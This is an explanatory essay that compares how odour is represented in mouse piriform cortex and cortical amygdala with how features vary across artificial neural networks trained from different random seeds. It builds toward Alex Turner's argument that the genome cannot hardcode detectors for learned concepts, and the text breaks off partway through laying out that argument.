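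Smelling begins when odour molecules bind to receptors on neurons in the nose. A mouse has about 1,000 types of receptor, and each neuron uses one type. Neurons with the same receptor are scattered across part of the nose's lining, but their axons meet at two points on the olfactory bulb, at the front of the brain. These points, called glomeruli, are in nearly the same places in every mouse. Most odours bind to several types of receptor, so each odour activates its own combination of glomeruli, and that combination is much the same across mice.

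The bulb's output neurons carry this pattern to several regions. In *Distinct representations of olfactory information in different cortical centres*, Sosulski, Bloom and colleagues (2011) compared two of them: the piriform cortex, which is the largest olfactory area of the cortex, and the cortical amygdala, which lies on the surface of the amygdala. They placed a dye-filled glass electrode at a single glomerulus and used pulses of current to drive the dye into the 6 to 17 output neurons connected to that glomerulus. Five days later, they looked at where the dyed axons ended.

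In the piriform cortex, the axons spread over the whole region without concentrating in any part. Axons from the same glomerulus in two mice looked no more alike than axons from two different glomeruli, and the team could not tell the glomeruli apart by any of its measurements. In the cortical amygdala, the axons from each glomerulus formed a broad patch in a similar place in different mice. When a computer grouped 14 patches from three known glomeruli by position and shape, it assigned 79 per cent correctly. The patches overlapped substantially, so cells in one spot could combine signals from several glomeruli.

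Sosulski and colleagues concluded that the two regions probably have different functions. If the bulb's connections to the piriform cortex are random, only experience can give an odour's pattern of activity there a good or bad meaning, so innate responses must depend on a region with predictable input. But the dye showed only where the axons went, and axons that spread across the whole piriform cortex could still connect only to particular cells. The tracing alone therefore doesn't prove that the wiring is random.

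### Piriform cells have no fixed meaning

The activity of piriform cells is as scattered as their input. Stettler and Axel (2009) used optical recordings to show that each odour activates a different set of cells, spread across the region with no visible order. A cell that responds to one odour often responds to others with quite different chemical structures.

*Odor identity coding by distributed ensembles of neurons* reports recordings from an average of 242 piriform neurons at a time in anaesthetised mice. The neurons' joint activity was enough to identify the odour, even though their responses varied from trial to trial. The pattern of activity also changed substantially when the concentration changed a hundredfold, so even within one mouse, a circuit that uses this activity to identify odours has to work with more than one pattern per odour.

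If piriform neurons have no built-in meaning, it should be possible to give them one. Choi, Stettler and colleagues (2011) tested this without odours in *Driving Opposing Behaviors with Ensembles of Piriform Neurons*. They made a small, arbitrary group of piriform neurons sensitive to light, then activated them with a laser while giving the mouse either a reward or a shock. Afterwards, the light alone made the mouse approach or flee, depending on its training. The circuit that receives the piriform cortex's output must therefore have learned to link those neurons with reward or shock, which a circuit with fixed responses could not have done.

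### How similarity survives random wiring

Random wiring gives every mouse a different piriform code for the same odour, yet animals need to recognise that two odours are alike. This is even more puzzling in people, because we mostly agree that lemons smell more like oranges than like petrol. Schaffer, Stettler and colleagues (2018), in *Odor Perception on the Two Sides of the Brain*, used optical imaging in mice and a mathematical model to show that similarities between odours are preserved from the olfactory bulb to the piriform cortex.

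A simplified version of the mathematics shows why. Let gⱼ(a) be the activity of glomerulus j for odour a, relative to its average, and let Jᵢⱼ be the strength of its connection to piriform cell i. The cell's total input is

xᵢ(a) = Jᵢ₁g₁(a) + Jᵢ₂g₂(a) + … + Jᵢₙgₙ(a)

Suppose that the connection strengths are independent random numbers with an average of zero and a variance of σ². (Real connections from the bulb are excitatory, but inhibition within the cortex can subtract the average.) To find how similar two odours a and b are in the cortex, multiply each cell's input for a by its input for b and average over all the cells. The terms that combine two different glomeruli average out to zero, which leaves

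average of xᵢ(a)xᵢ(b) = σ² × [g₁(a)g₁(b) + g₂(a)g₂(b) + … + gₙ(a)gₙ(b)]

The bracket contains only activity in the bulb, so two odours that are similar in the bulb will be similar in the cortex, whatever the random numbers are. But if we compare cell i in Anna with cell i in Ben, whose connections are a separate set of random numbers, the average product is zero even when both are smelling the same odour.

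Cells also fire only when their input passes a threshold, which reduces the similarity without eliminating it. The table is an illustration that assumes the inputs follow a bell curve and each odour makes the 5 per cent of cells with the strongest input fire.

| Correlation between two odours in the bulb | Cells active for the first odour that also fire for the second, in the same brain | The same comparison with cells in matching positions in another brain |
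|---|---|---|
| 0 (unrelated) | 5% | 5% |
| 0.5 | 24% | 5% |
| 0.8 | 50% | 5% |
| 1 (the same odour) | 100% | 5% |

If Anna learns to like the smell of one flower, a similar flower will activate some of the same cells and produce part of the same response. Ben's brain will learn the response from a different set of cells, but the overlap between the two flowers is the same in his brain, so he will generalise from one to the other about as much as she does. According to the Kavli Foundation's *A Rose is a Rose is a Rose*, Schaffer concludes that two people need only a little shared experience to agree about smells, not experience of every odour.

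Only the right-hand column applies to a fixed reader. Weights that detect fox odour in one brain do no better than chance in another. Schaffer and colleagues point out that random wiring gives each hemisphere its own code, so the weights would also do no better than chance in the other half of the same brain.

Two people need a great many cells to agree about faint similarities between odours. Schaffer's model could distinguish and categorise odours with far fewer neurons than the piriform cortex has, but generalising consistently might take all of them. In the illustration above, a correlation of 0.02 in the bulb raises the overlap from 5 per cent to about 5.4 per cent. With 1,000 cells, that means an average of 2.7 shared cells instead of 2.5, but the number varies by about 1.5 by chance, so Anna and Ben would often disagree about which of two odours was the closer match. With a million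 cells, roughly the number in a mouse's piriform cortex, it means about 2,720 shared cells instead of 2,500, and the number varies by only about 50 by chance.

The real piriform cortex probably does more than preserve the similarities it receives. *Structure and flexibility in cortical representations of odour space* (Pashkovski et al., 2020) reports that both the olfactory bulb and the piriform cortex of mice represent the relations between odours, but that the cortex groups related odours together more strongly. The relations in the cortex were similar across mice, although experience could change them. This matches the hyperalignment results in the visual cortex, where the relations between activity patterns are much the same across people, although different voxels carry the patterns.

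### Matching the two nostrils

Each half of the olfactory cortex receives signals directly from the nostril on its own side, and signals from the other nostril through the other half. *Bilateral Alignment of Receptive Fields in the Olfactory Cortex* reports that, in individual mouse neurons, responses to odours through one nostril are correlated with responses through the other. They should be unrelated if all of these connections were random. A decoder trained on responses to one nostril also worked well on responses to the other.

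The paper's calculations rule out purely random connections as an explanation for the match, but show that Hebbian plasticity, in which connections between cells that fire together grow stronger, explains it easily. An odour usually enters both nostrils at once, so each half of the cortex would have many chances to learn which cells in the other half correspond to its own. If this is right, one half of the brain has to learn the other half's code, even though the same genome built both.

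Another possible route is an indirect pathway between matching glomeruli in the left and right bulbs, which the review *Bilateral and unilateral odor processing and odor perception* describes. A signal that took this route would reach each half of the cortex through that half's own bulb, so the cells would respond to the same odours through either nostril without any learning. The pathway works because glomeruli, unlike piriform cells, have fixed positions that genes can use as addresses.

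### What the same design does in flies

Flies have a similar arrangement, although their lineage separated from ours some 600 million years ago. Axons from neurons with the same receptor meet at glomeruli, and from there the signals split. One branch runs to fixed places in the lateral horn, a region for innate responses to odours. The other runs to the mushroom body, which flies need for learning about odours. There, thousands of neurons called Kenyon cells play the role of piriform cells.

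Kenyon cells pass their signals to a small number of output neurons. Input to the Kenyon cells is random, and their responses to an odour differ from fly to fly, yet the output neurons respond in similar ways across flies. The output neurons look like a fixed reader that works even though the differences between flies should make it fail, especially since the similarity doesn't depend on learning. *Multiple network properties overcome random connectivity to enable stereotypic sensory responses* (Mittal, Gupta and colleagues, 2020) tries to explain this similarity.

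Mittal and colleagues found that output neurons respond similarly across flies because each one adds up the activity of many Kenyon cells. Adding up so many inputs averages out random differences in wiring, so an odour that excites the mushroom body more than another does will also excite an output neuron more in every fly. But the output neuron responds only to the total, as the derivation for exchangeable cells predicts, so it would be a poor way to recognise a particular predator.

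### How random is the wiring?

The wiring is only approximately random in both animals. In the fly, Zheng and colleagues traced the connections in electron microscope images and found that glomeruli for food odours converge on the same Kenyon cells more often than chance predicts (*Structured sampling of olfactory input by the fly mushroom body*, 2022). In the mouse, researchers mapped the outputs of 5,309 neurons in the bulb and 30,433 in the piriform cortex, at least a hundred times more than in earlier studies, and found some structure in the wiring between the two regions.

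The outputs of the piriform cortex are more orderly than its inputs. Chen and Wilson (2026), in *Spatial segregation of piriform output neurons toward cognitive and emotional networks*, injected tracers into two areas that receive piriform signals, the basolateral amygdala and the lateral orbitofrontal cortex, which is behind the forehead. The piriform neurons projecting to one area were in different places from those projecting to the other, and very few projected to both. This arrangement could allow genes to route piriform signals to an emotional circuit, but genes still couldn't determine which odours those signals represented as long as every part of the piriform cortex received signals about a similar mixture of odours.

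Structure in the inputs would matter more. If food odours do activate the same cells more often than chance predicts, those cells aren't fully interchangeable, and a downstream neuron with fixed wiring could use the bias to detect something like "food". It is unclear how far this holds in mammals.

### Codes that change from month to month

The piriform code also changes over time within one animal, which is a further problem for anything that has to read it. Schoonover and colleagues (2021), in *Representational drift in primary olfactory cortex*, recorded from the same piriform neurons in mice for weeks. On any given day the neurons' activity distinguished the odours well, but the cells that responded to each odour gradually changed. A decoder trained on the first day performed close to chance after 32 days. Pairing an odour with a shock did not stabilise the responses to it.

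Tracking one neuron for a month is difficult, and some mistakes are likely because the electrodes may have moved and recorded different cells by the end. However, drift was slower for an odour that the mice smelled every day and sped up again when the daily exposure stopped. Electrode movement alone would not explain this pattern, because it would not depend on what the mice had been smelling.

Drift is a problem for circuits that learn to read the odour code, as well as for those with fixed wiring. A circuit that learned its weights only once would stop recognising the odour within weeks, yet animals remember smells for much longer. Perhaps the circuit keeps adjusting its weights as the code changes, or the lasting memory is stored elsewhere. The result led Schoonover and colleagues to question what the piriform cortex contributes to odour perception.

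### The cortical amygdala and innate responses

A young mouse can still avoid foxes, because its innate response doesn't need a stable code from the piriform cortex. *Neural Circuitry for Stress Information of Environmental and Internal Odor Worlds*, a review, describes mice that lack the glomeruli in the upper part of the olfactory bulb. These mice show no fear of trimethylthiazoline, a chemical in fox secretions, but they learn to fear it if they smell it while an injection is making them ill. Evidently they can still smell the chemical with their remaining glomeruli, but have lost the ones needed for the innate fear.

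Root, Denny and colleagues (2014), in *The participation of cortical amygdala in innate, odor-driven behavior*, looked for the next stage of the innate pathway. They put mice in a square chamber and pumped an odour into one quarter of it. A mouse indifferent to the odour would spend 25 per cent of its time there. The mice had a light-sensitive protein that silences neurons, so a laser could block the bulb's signals to one region without blocking its other outputs. The table converts the paper's scores into the share of time the mice spent in the quarter with the odour. The rose odour is 2-phenylethanol, a rose-oil component that mice like.

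| What the laser silenced | Odour | Mice | Time with the odour, laser off | Time with the odour, laser on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The olfactory bulb | Fox | 3 | 5% | 21% |
| The bulb's input to the cortical amygdala | Fox | 11 | 9% | 23% |
| The bulb's input to the cortical amygdala | Rose | 6 | 37% | 23% |
| Neurons of the cortical amygdala | Fox | 5 | 8% | 21% |

With the cortical amygdala silenced, the mice were nearly indifferent to both odours, and their usual responses returned when the laser was turned off. Eight other mice still avoided fox odour when the bulb's input to their piriform cortex was silenced. As Root and colleagues acknowledge, the piriform cortex is large and the laser may have reached too little of it, which weakens the contrast between the two results.

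Next they tried to produce the behaviour without an odour. They used mice whose neurons became sensitive to light if they were active during a certain period. Six mice smelled fox odour during that period. Later, whenever one of them entered a particular quarter of the chamber, a laser activated the cells that had responded to the odour. These mice spent only about 13 per cent of their time in that quarter. Four mice whose labelled cells had responded to rose odour spent about 36 per cent of their time there, and activating cells that had responded to a neutral odour had no clear effect. These cells could drive behaviour without training, unlike Choi's piriform cells, which needed training to drive either attraction or avoidance.

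Nearly all of this evidence comes from rodents. *Human Primary Olfactory Amygdala Subregions Form Distinct Functional Networks* suggests that the human cortical amygdala may also have a role in innate responses to smell, but calls for more research.

### A distributed code here too

Root's results suggested that the cortical amygdala has separate cells for good and bad odours. Only 4 per cent of the cells activated by rose odour also responded to fox odour. Unpleasant odours activated cells throughout the region, including the front, while pleasant ones activated mainly the back.

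Recordings of individual neurons did not show this division. Iurilli and Datta (2017), in *Population Coding in an Innately Relevant Olfactory Area*, compared the cortical amygdala with the piriform cortex and found that the two regions encode odours in similar ways despite their very different inputs. Both represent an odour's identity through the joint activity of scattered cells. They found no sign that cells in the cortical amygdala encoded whether an odour was attractive or aversive, or that cells responding to different odours were in different places.

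Howe, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Control of innate olfactory valence by segregated cortical amygdala circuits*, suspected that the two earlier studies had different results for technical reasons. Root's labelling method detects only strong activity over minutes, while Iurilli and Datta used two-second puffs of odour and recorded mostly from the middle of the region. Howe's team therefore gave longer and repeated exposures to two attractive, two neutral and two aversive odours, and recorded 345 neurons from the front and back of the region in 13 mice.

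The results matched those of Iurilli and Datta. About a third of the neurons (34.5 per cent) responded to one of the six odours, 10 per cent to two, and few to more. The neurons didn't respond preferentially to good or bad odours, and each odour activated similar proportions of cells at the front and the back. A decoder that used many neurons at once identified the odours well, but it was no more likely to confuse two bad odours than to confuse a bad one with a good one.

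Yet stimulating the region did produce approach or avoidance, and the direction depended on the location. When Howe and colleagues switched on cells at the front, mice avoided the part of the chamber where it happened. When they switched on cells at the back, mice preferred it. (An earlier version of the paper's abstract gives the two ends the wrong way round, and the final abstract reverses the effects of the two output pathways described below, but the results sections are consistent.)

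The two ends also contain different cells. Most excitatory neurons at the front use the gene VGluT2, and nearly all of those at the back use a related gene, VGluT1. Stimulating VGluT2 cells caused avoidance, while stimulating VGluT1 cells caused attraction. But cell type does not fully explain these responses, because silencing the VGluT2 cells left the mice's fear of fox odour intact.

The target of a cell's axon was a better guide to its role in behaviour. Cells at the front project mainly to the medial amygdala, which is involved in defensive behaviour, and cells at the back project mainly to the nucleus accumbens, which is important for reward. Silencing the cells that project to the medial amygdala reduced avoidance of fox odour but did not affect attraction to rose odour. Silencing those that project to the nucleus accumbens abolished the attraction but did not affect the avoidance.

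### How does an odour choose its output?

These findings don't explain why mice avoid fox odour. If the odour activates the front and back of the region equally, it should drive avoidance and attraction equally. In one of Howe's experiments, the team labelled cells that had responded to fox odour, then stimulated only the labelled cells at the back, and the mice approached. Some of the cells that respond to fox odour therefore promote attraction, and in a normal mouse something must outweigh their effect.

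A small imbalance might be enough, and the recordings could easily have missed it. Suppose that fox odour activates 6 per cent of cells at the front and 5 per cent at the back. A sample of 170 cells from each end would contain about 10 active cells at the front and 8 or 9 at the back, with chance variation of about 3 in each number, so an experiment of that size could not detect the difference. But if each end had 40,000 cells that responded independently, the totals would be 2,400 and 2,000, with chance variation of less than 50 in each. A circuit that compared the two outputs would almost always detect the difference. In Root's study, counts of labelled active cells along the whole length of the region did show more at the front for aversive odours.

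Alternatively, the average imbalance might be zero, and the outputs might depend on particular combinations of cells. In the piriform cortex, a fixed readout couldn't use such combinations, because they would differ from mouse to mouse. In the cortical amygdala, they might be partly predictable, since each glomerulus sends its axons to a similar place in every mouse. The experiments don't settle which explanation is right. Howe's mice also had their heads held still and showed no reliable approach or avoidance during recording, so a signal for whether an odour is good or bad might appear only when a mouse is free to act on it.

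On either explanation, a distributed code doesn't rule out an innate response, as long as the input has the same meaning in every animal. The gene for a receptor determines both which molecules a neuron detects and, in large part, which glomerulus its axon joins, so a connection from that glomerulus already carries information about fox odour before the mouse has smelled anything. The artificial "genome" relied on this kind of predictable input when it generated a network to recognise digits, but the camper's concept of a snake has no receptor of its own to provide it.

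Experience can still affect the innate pathway. *Experience-dependent critical period for synaptic plasticity in the rat olfactory amygdala* reports a period when experience influences how readily connections in that region change. Adult mice can also override their innate responses to odours. In *The Orbitofrontal Cortex Is Required for Learned Modulation of Innate Olfactory Behavior*, Miyamoto, Stark and colleagues (2024) made thirsty mice choose between two water ports, one with an attractive odour and one with an aversive odour. The mice first preferred the attractive port, but switched to the other when the attractive port supplied water less often.

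## Artificial networks trained from different random starting points

Nobody can raise the same person twice to see whether the concept "snake" ends up in the same cells, but a similar experiment is easy with an artificial neural network. The network's connection strengths, or weights, start as random numbers, and training gradually adjusts them to reduce errors. A number called the seed determines the starting weights, and often the order of the training data too. Researchers can train two networks of the same design on the same data with different seeds, then compare every unit (artificial neuron) in one with every unit in the other.

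### Swapping two units

A made-up network shows what to expect. It has two inputs. T is 1 if an object is thin and M is 1 if it is moving, and otherwise they are 0. Between the inputs and the output lies a hidden layer of two units:

h₁ = max(0, T + M − 1)

h₂ = max(0, T − M)

y = h₁ − h₂

The first unit responds only to something thin that moves, such as a snake, and the second only to something thin that stays still, such as a rope. An output of 1 means "run away" and −1 means "pick it up". Now swap the two units, along with all their incoming and outgoing weights:

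h₁ = max(0, T − M)

h₂ = max(0, T + M − 1)

y = −h₁ + h₂

| Input (illustration) | Units before the swap | Output | Units after the swap | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Snake (thin, moving) | 1, 0 | 1 | 0, 1 | 1 |
| Rope (thin, still) | 0, 1 | −1 | 1, 0 | −1 |
| Rolling ball (not thin, moving) | 0, 0 | 0 | 0, 0 | 0 |

The output is a sum, and the order of the terms doesn't matter, so the two networks give the same output for every input. Training adjusts the weights to reduce errors in the output, and those errors are the same for both arrangements. Both units' starting weights come from the same random distribution, so the snake feature is equally likely to end up in either unit. This interchangeability of units is called permutation symmetry, and it gives a layer of ten units 3,628,800 equivalent arrangements.

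A fixed reader connected to the first unit before training would detect snakes in one of these networks and ropes in the other. The derivation for exchangeable cells therefore applies exactly to the units of an ordinary hidden layer.

### Early comparisons

The numbering of units in a network is arbitrary, so researchers have to match units across networks by what they respond to. Li, Yosinski and colleagues (2015), in *Convergent Learning*, tried pairing units one to one, predicting one unit from a few units in the other network, and matching whole groups. According to the summary in *Agent Embeddings* (2018), image classifiers reliably learned similar edge detectors in their early layers, but features closer to the meaning of a picture sometimes differed.

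Other researchers stopped matching units and compared geometry instead. A popular measure is centered kernel alignment (CKA), a relative of representational similarity analysis. For each network, it makes a table of how similar the responses to every pair of inputs are, after subtracting each unit's average activity. If K is one network's table and L the other's,

CKA = ΣKᵢⱼLᵢⱼ / √(ΣKᵢⱼ² × ΣLᵢⱼ²)

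where each sum runs over all pairs of inputs. The result is 1 if the tables are identical up to scale. Swapping or rotating the units changes neither table, so it doesn't change the score.

The geometry of a network's representations also depends on its random starting weights. For *Individual differences among deep neural network models* (2020), Mehrer, Spoerer and colleagues trained image classifiers that differed only in those weights. The networks were about equally accurate, but their intermediate and higher layers represented images in substantially different ways. Mehrer and colleagues traced the differences to how the networks arranged individual examples within each category, which the task only partly determines.

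In *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024) looked for matching neurons in five language models trained from different seeds. They correlated the activity of every pair of neurons over 100 million tokens (words or pieces of words). Only 1 to 5 per cent of neurons were "universal", meaning that they had counterparts that consistently responded to the same text. The seed must therefore affect which features single neurons represent as well as their order, because reordering alone would leave every neuron with a counterpart.

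According to *Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025), the few universal neurons appear early in training, more than 80 per cent of them remain universal at later stages, and deleting them makes the model's predictions significantly worse. Networks can resemble each other more on a large scale than in detail. *Embryology of a Language Model* (2025) compared four language models trained from different seeds and found that their overall structure was very similar, though one part of it developed through different stages.

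### Features that depend on the seed

Many neurons in language models respond to several unrelated things, so single neurons may be the wrong place to look for concepts. A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network that tries to break a layer's activity down into more meaningful features. It first turns the activity h into a long list of feature strengths z, then uses that list to rebuild the activity as ĥ:

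z = σ(W_enc h + b_enc)

ĥ = W_dec z + b_dec

Training adjusts the weights W and the constants b to make ĥ as close to h as possible. The function σ sets most of the list to zero. The common TopK version keeps only the k largest values. Each feature has its own column in W_dec, which gives the direction it adds to the activity. Researchers then look at the texts that activate a feature and try to describe what those texts have in common.

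Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two autoencoders on the same layer of the language model Pythia 160M, using the same data in the same order. Only their starting weights differed. An algorithm paired their 32,768 features to make the average similarity as high as possible. A pair counted as shared if matching by incoming weights and matching by outgoing weights both produced it, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 each time (1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated).

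Only 42 per cent of features were shared. In a larger autoencoder for Llama 3 8B, with 131,000 features, 30 per cent were shared. When Paulo and Belrose trained nine autoencoders on Pythia, about 35 per cent of the features in one appeared in none of the other eight. Some of these unmatched features were easy to interpret. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, but its closest match in another autoencoder responded to short groups of characters inside longer words.

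By contrast, the earlier paper *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2024) reported that training was robust across two seeds. Paulo and Belrose note that earlier studies used fewer features and a different σ, and that they too found more overlap under those conditions.

In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2. About 52 per cent of features were stable, reappearing in at least 95 per cent of the other autoencoders, and about 10 per cent were unstable, reappearing in at most 5 per cent. Stable features more often corresponded to phrases, grammatical roles or broader meanings, while unstable ones tended to respond to fragments of words or punctuation. Removing stable features damaged the model's predictions much more than removing unstable ones,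 even when four times as many unstable features were removed. Longer training reduced the share of unstable features, which levelled off at about 8 per cent.

Together, the unstable features occupied much the same part of the activity space in every run, though individually they pointed in different directions, so they were not just noise. Similarly, two people can describe the same flat field with different pairs of axes, one using north and east and the other northeast and southeast. Gerasimov and colleagues tested this explanation on artificial data with 100 known features, 20 of which lay in a single plane. The autoencoders recovered the other 80 almost perfectly, but a feature in the plane had only about a 25 per cent chance of reappearing with another seed. The researchers caution that this may not explain every unstable feature in a real language model.

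In both studies, the language model stayed the same and only the autoencoder's seed changed, so the results don't measure how much language models differ. They do show that one set of activity patterns can be divided into features in several reasonable ways, so the question of where a trained network stores "snake" may not always have a single answer.

### Do large models converge on one geometry?

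The relations between concepts might be the same across networks even if the units and some of the features depend on the seed. Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) argue in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that they increasingly are. As vision models and language models get larger, they become more alike in which things they represent as similar. The paper suggests that the models are converging on a shared statistical model of reality.

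*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) found that part of the trend comes from the measurements. Two unrelated networks can get a high CKA score if they have many units and are tested on few inputs. For example, if two unrelated networks each have d independent units that vary equally, their score on n inputs is about d/(n + d). With 1,000 inputs, the score is 0.09 for 100 units, 0.5 for 1,000 units and 0.8 for 4,000.

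Depth causes a similar problem, because researchers often compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match. Two 12-layer models give 144 chances of a high score, and two 48-layer models give 2,304. To correct for both problems, Gröger and colleagues shuffled one model's inputs, so that its response to a picture of a dog might be paired with a caption about a train. They recalculated the score many times this way and counted only agreement beyond what the shuffled data produced.

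After this correction, the trend towards a shared overall geometry largely disappeared. The same items were still close neighbours across models, but the distances between them did not match.

*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) argues that this comparison changed two things at once. The test of neighbours was local and ignored exact distances, while the tests of overall geometry were large-scale and depended on them. The paper therefore adds a large-scale test that ignores exact distances. The test finds the shortest set of links that connects all the items in each model, then counts how many links two models share. Larger models agreed more on this test too. Agreement weakened at both scales when the links also had to have similar lengths.

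Their strictest tests require the lengths of links to match very closely. At the middle setting, a link whose length differs by 10 per cent between the models counts for less than 0.01 per cent as much as an exact match. Two models can therefore fail such a test and still have fairly similar geometry. But if brains are like these models, a genome listing which concepts are neighbours would be more useful than one listing the exact distances between them.

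Some shared geometry may not come from learning. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) reports an average CKA of 0.864 between untrained language models, compared with 0.612 between trained ones. The untrained models' weights were random, but random weights can preserve similarities between inputs, as the random wiring to the piriform cortex does. Two networks could therefore have similar geometry because they received the same inputs, even if neither had learned any concepts.

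### Matching networks without shared examples

Hyperalignment uses people's responses to the same film to find the rotation between their brains, but shared examples like these are not always necessary. Text encoders turn a piece of text into a list of numbers called an embedding. In *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained a program, vec2vec, to translate between the embeddings of two encoders. They trained it on a million texts embedded by one encoder and a million different texts embedded by the other, with no information about which texts had similar meanings.

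The researchers trained vec2vec to meet three requirements. Its translated embeddings had to be hard to distinguish from genuine ones, as judged by a second network trained to spot the difference. Translating an embedding there and back had to roughly recover the original. Translation also had to preserve the similarities between embeddings. To test vec2vec, the researchers translated embeddings of new texts and looked for each one's counterpart among 8,192 candidates. For encoders built on different earlier models, the correct counterpart ranked first 82 to 100 per cent of the time.

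The method was less reliable when the material was less familiar. The corresponding figure ranged from 1 to 60 per cent on medical records, and from 0 to 72 per cent for translations to or from CLIP, an encoder trained partly on images. The method also needed a lot of data. For one pair of encoders, accuracy rose from 1 per cent with 10,000 embeddings from the first encoder to 81 per cent with 50,000.

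*mini-vec2vec* (Dar, 2025) showed that a much simpler procedure works as well. It sorts each encoder's embeddings into about 20 clusters and calculates how similar those clusters are to each other. It then looks for the pairing of clusters between the two encoders that makes their similarities agree best. The table gives a made-up example with three clusters, whose names are only for the reader because the procedure doesn't have them.

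| First encoder (illustration) | Similarity | Second encoder | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Snakes and ropes | 0.6 | Q and R | 0.6 |
| Snakes and houses | 0.3 | P and R | 0.3 |
| Ropes and houses | 0.1 | P and Q | 0.1 |

The only pairing that fits is R with snakes, Q with ropes and P with houses. The procedure repeats this step 30 times with different clusters, uses the matches to roughly pair individual embeddings, and calculates a rotation with the same kind of formula as hyperalignment. It then applies the rotation, pairs the embeddings again and improves the rotation in small steps. With about 26,000 texts for each encoder, the right counterpart ranked first 96 to 100 per cent of the time. The process took less than ten minutes on an ordinary processor.

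Matching pictures to words is harder. Schnaus, Dagès and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Geometry As A Rosetta Stone*, aligned vision models with language models without using any captioned pictures. On average, 15.4 per cent of the candidates were closer to a translated item than its true match was, compared with 50 per cent for guessing and 0.06 per cent for CLIP, which learned from 400 million captioned pictures. Among 1,000 captions, the unpaired method would therefore rank the right one about 155th. It could roughly identify what kind of thing a picture showed, and adding up to 100 captioned pictures improved it substantially.

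In *Identifiable alignment of unpaired representations*, Syrota, Lopez I Serrano and colleagues (2026) worked out when a match of this kind is unique. If a network's embeddings are spread perfectly evenly over a sphere, every rotation fits equally well, so the right one can't be identified. One dense cluster rules out most rotations, but the sphere can still turn about the axis through that cluster. A second, smaller cluster leaves only a mirror image as an alternative, and a third, even smaller one away from the mirror's plane rules that out too. Syrota and colleagues prove that nearly all distributions are lopsided enough to give a unique match, provided that both networks represent the same data and the method measures distances in a way that doesn't depend on how each was trained.

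These results show that alignment doesn't always need shared examples. They also make it less far-fetched that a circuit could find "snake" from relations stored in the genome. The genome would need only 190 numbers to store the similarities among 20 clusters. However, the circuit would still not be a fixed reader, because it would need to sample thousands of the person's own activity patterns, sort them into clusters and search for the best match. A person's experience may also differ too much from the genome's template, and the poor results on medical records suggest that this could be a serious problem.

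### Finding a concept and predicting its address

Researchers can often find a concept in a trained network, but this is a different task from predicting, before training, where it will be. To find it, they run examples that involve the concept and examples that don't through the network, then subtract one average activity pattern from the other. The difference gives the weights for a probe, a tool for detecting the concept in the network's activity.

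In the two-unit network, this means subtracting the pattern for a rope from the pattern for a snake. The resulting probe is (1, 0) − (0, 1) = (1, −1) before the swap and (−1, 1) after it. Each probe works perfectly in its own network and always gives the wrong answer in the other. Someone who had to choose weights before training might try the average of the two, which is (0, 0) and detects nothing.

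A probe can go wrong even with good labels if, for example, every text about snakes also mentions a zoo, because it may then detect zoos instead of snakes. But its labels supply the same kind of information as a teaching signal, and researchers can train a new probe for every network. Because the probe is fitted to each network, its success is weak evidence that genes could predict where a concept will be represented.

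A feature's location is predictable if networks start from the same weights. Training again with the same seed, data and settings should put the snake feature back in the same unit. A less obvious example comes from Jha's study, where three of the encoders (GTE, E5 and Stella) were based on BERT, an earlier language model. When the researchers compared embeddings from these three directly, without translation, the right counterpart came first at least 99 per cent of the time, against about 0 per cent for every other pair of encoders in that test.

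This is probably because all three encoders inherited features that BERT had already learned. Their later training changed those features without scrambling them. A fixed reader could work in people if genes gave every newborn cortex a similarly detailed starting point, down to the weights of individual connections, but the genome is too small to list those weights.

### How far the comparison with brains holds

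Ordinary artificial networks lack several things that help keep concepts in place in the brain. Their units have no position, all the units in a layer are usually of the same type, and every connection uses the same resources wherever it goes, whereas long axons take up more space and use more energy than short ones. Ordinary networks therefore can't show how much the location of face regions should vary between people. They are a better model of similar cells that lie close together within a region.

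In another respect, the networks may underestimate the differences between people, because people differ in both genes and experience, while two networks can be trained on the same data in the same order. Even then, changing only the random seed alters their higher layers.

Some addresses in an artificial network are fixed before training. In a language model with a given vocabulary, the output for a particular word has the same number whatever the random seed. A developer could therefore connect a reader to the output for "snake" in advance, much as genes can connect a circuit to a particular part of the retinal map. But the reader would detect when the model was about to produce the word "snake", so it could miss a long passage about a python that never used the word.

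Researchers have also built networks with a spatial layout. *Cortical topographic motifs emerge in a self-organized map of object space* takes the responses of 4,096 units near the output of AlexNet, an image classifier, and maps them onto a flat sheet. Each point on the sheet has a preferred pattern of responses. For every picture, the method finds the point whose pattern best matches the picture's, then moves that point's pattern and those of its neighbours slightly closer to it. As a result, nearby points come to respond to similar things. Separate regions for faces and scenes emerged, but some known features of the human layout did not.

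Smoothness alone doesn't determine where on the sheet the face region will form. Rotating and flipping a square sheet gives eight equally smooth layouts. If only the random starting values determine which layout develops, a region that forms near one corner with one seed could form near any other corner with a different seed. For the region to form in the same place each time, something outside the map has to fix its orientation.

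In the brain, the map of the visual field can provide an anchor, and connections with areas that control movement might provide another. Cortinovis, Truong and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating action topography in visual cortex and deep artificial neural networks*, found that responses to bodies, hands, tools and other objects that people handle form an overlapping sequence across part of the left visual cortex. They argue that this layout reflects what people do with things as well as how the things look.

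Anchoring a spatial network's inputs should make the location of its face region more consistent across random starting points. But two neighbouring units within that region could still swap the faces they respond to with almost no loss of smoothness.

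## The argument that the genome cannot point to a learned concept, and the objections

A developer who wants an artificial network to care about trees might plan to find its concept of a tree and reward the network whenever that concept is active. But nobody can know before training which units will represent trees. In *Human values & biases are inaccessible to the genome* (2022), the AI safety researcher Alex Turner argues that the same problem applies to genes and the human brain. If he is right, the fear of death doesn't come from a genetically specified circuit that detects the thought of death, and must have a less direct explanation.

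### Turner's argument

The essay doesn't number its premises, but the argument comes down to this:

1. People learn concepts such as "death" and "family" during life, and the cortex stores them.
2. The genome doesn't determine in advance which neurons will store a given concept, or in what code.
3. A hardcoded detector for a concept needs inputs from a predictable address.
4. Genes therefore can't hardcode a detector for such a concept.

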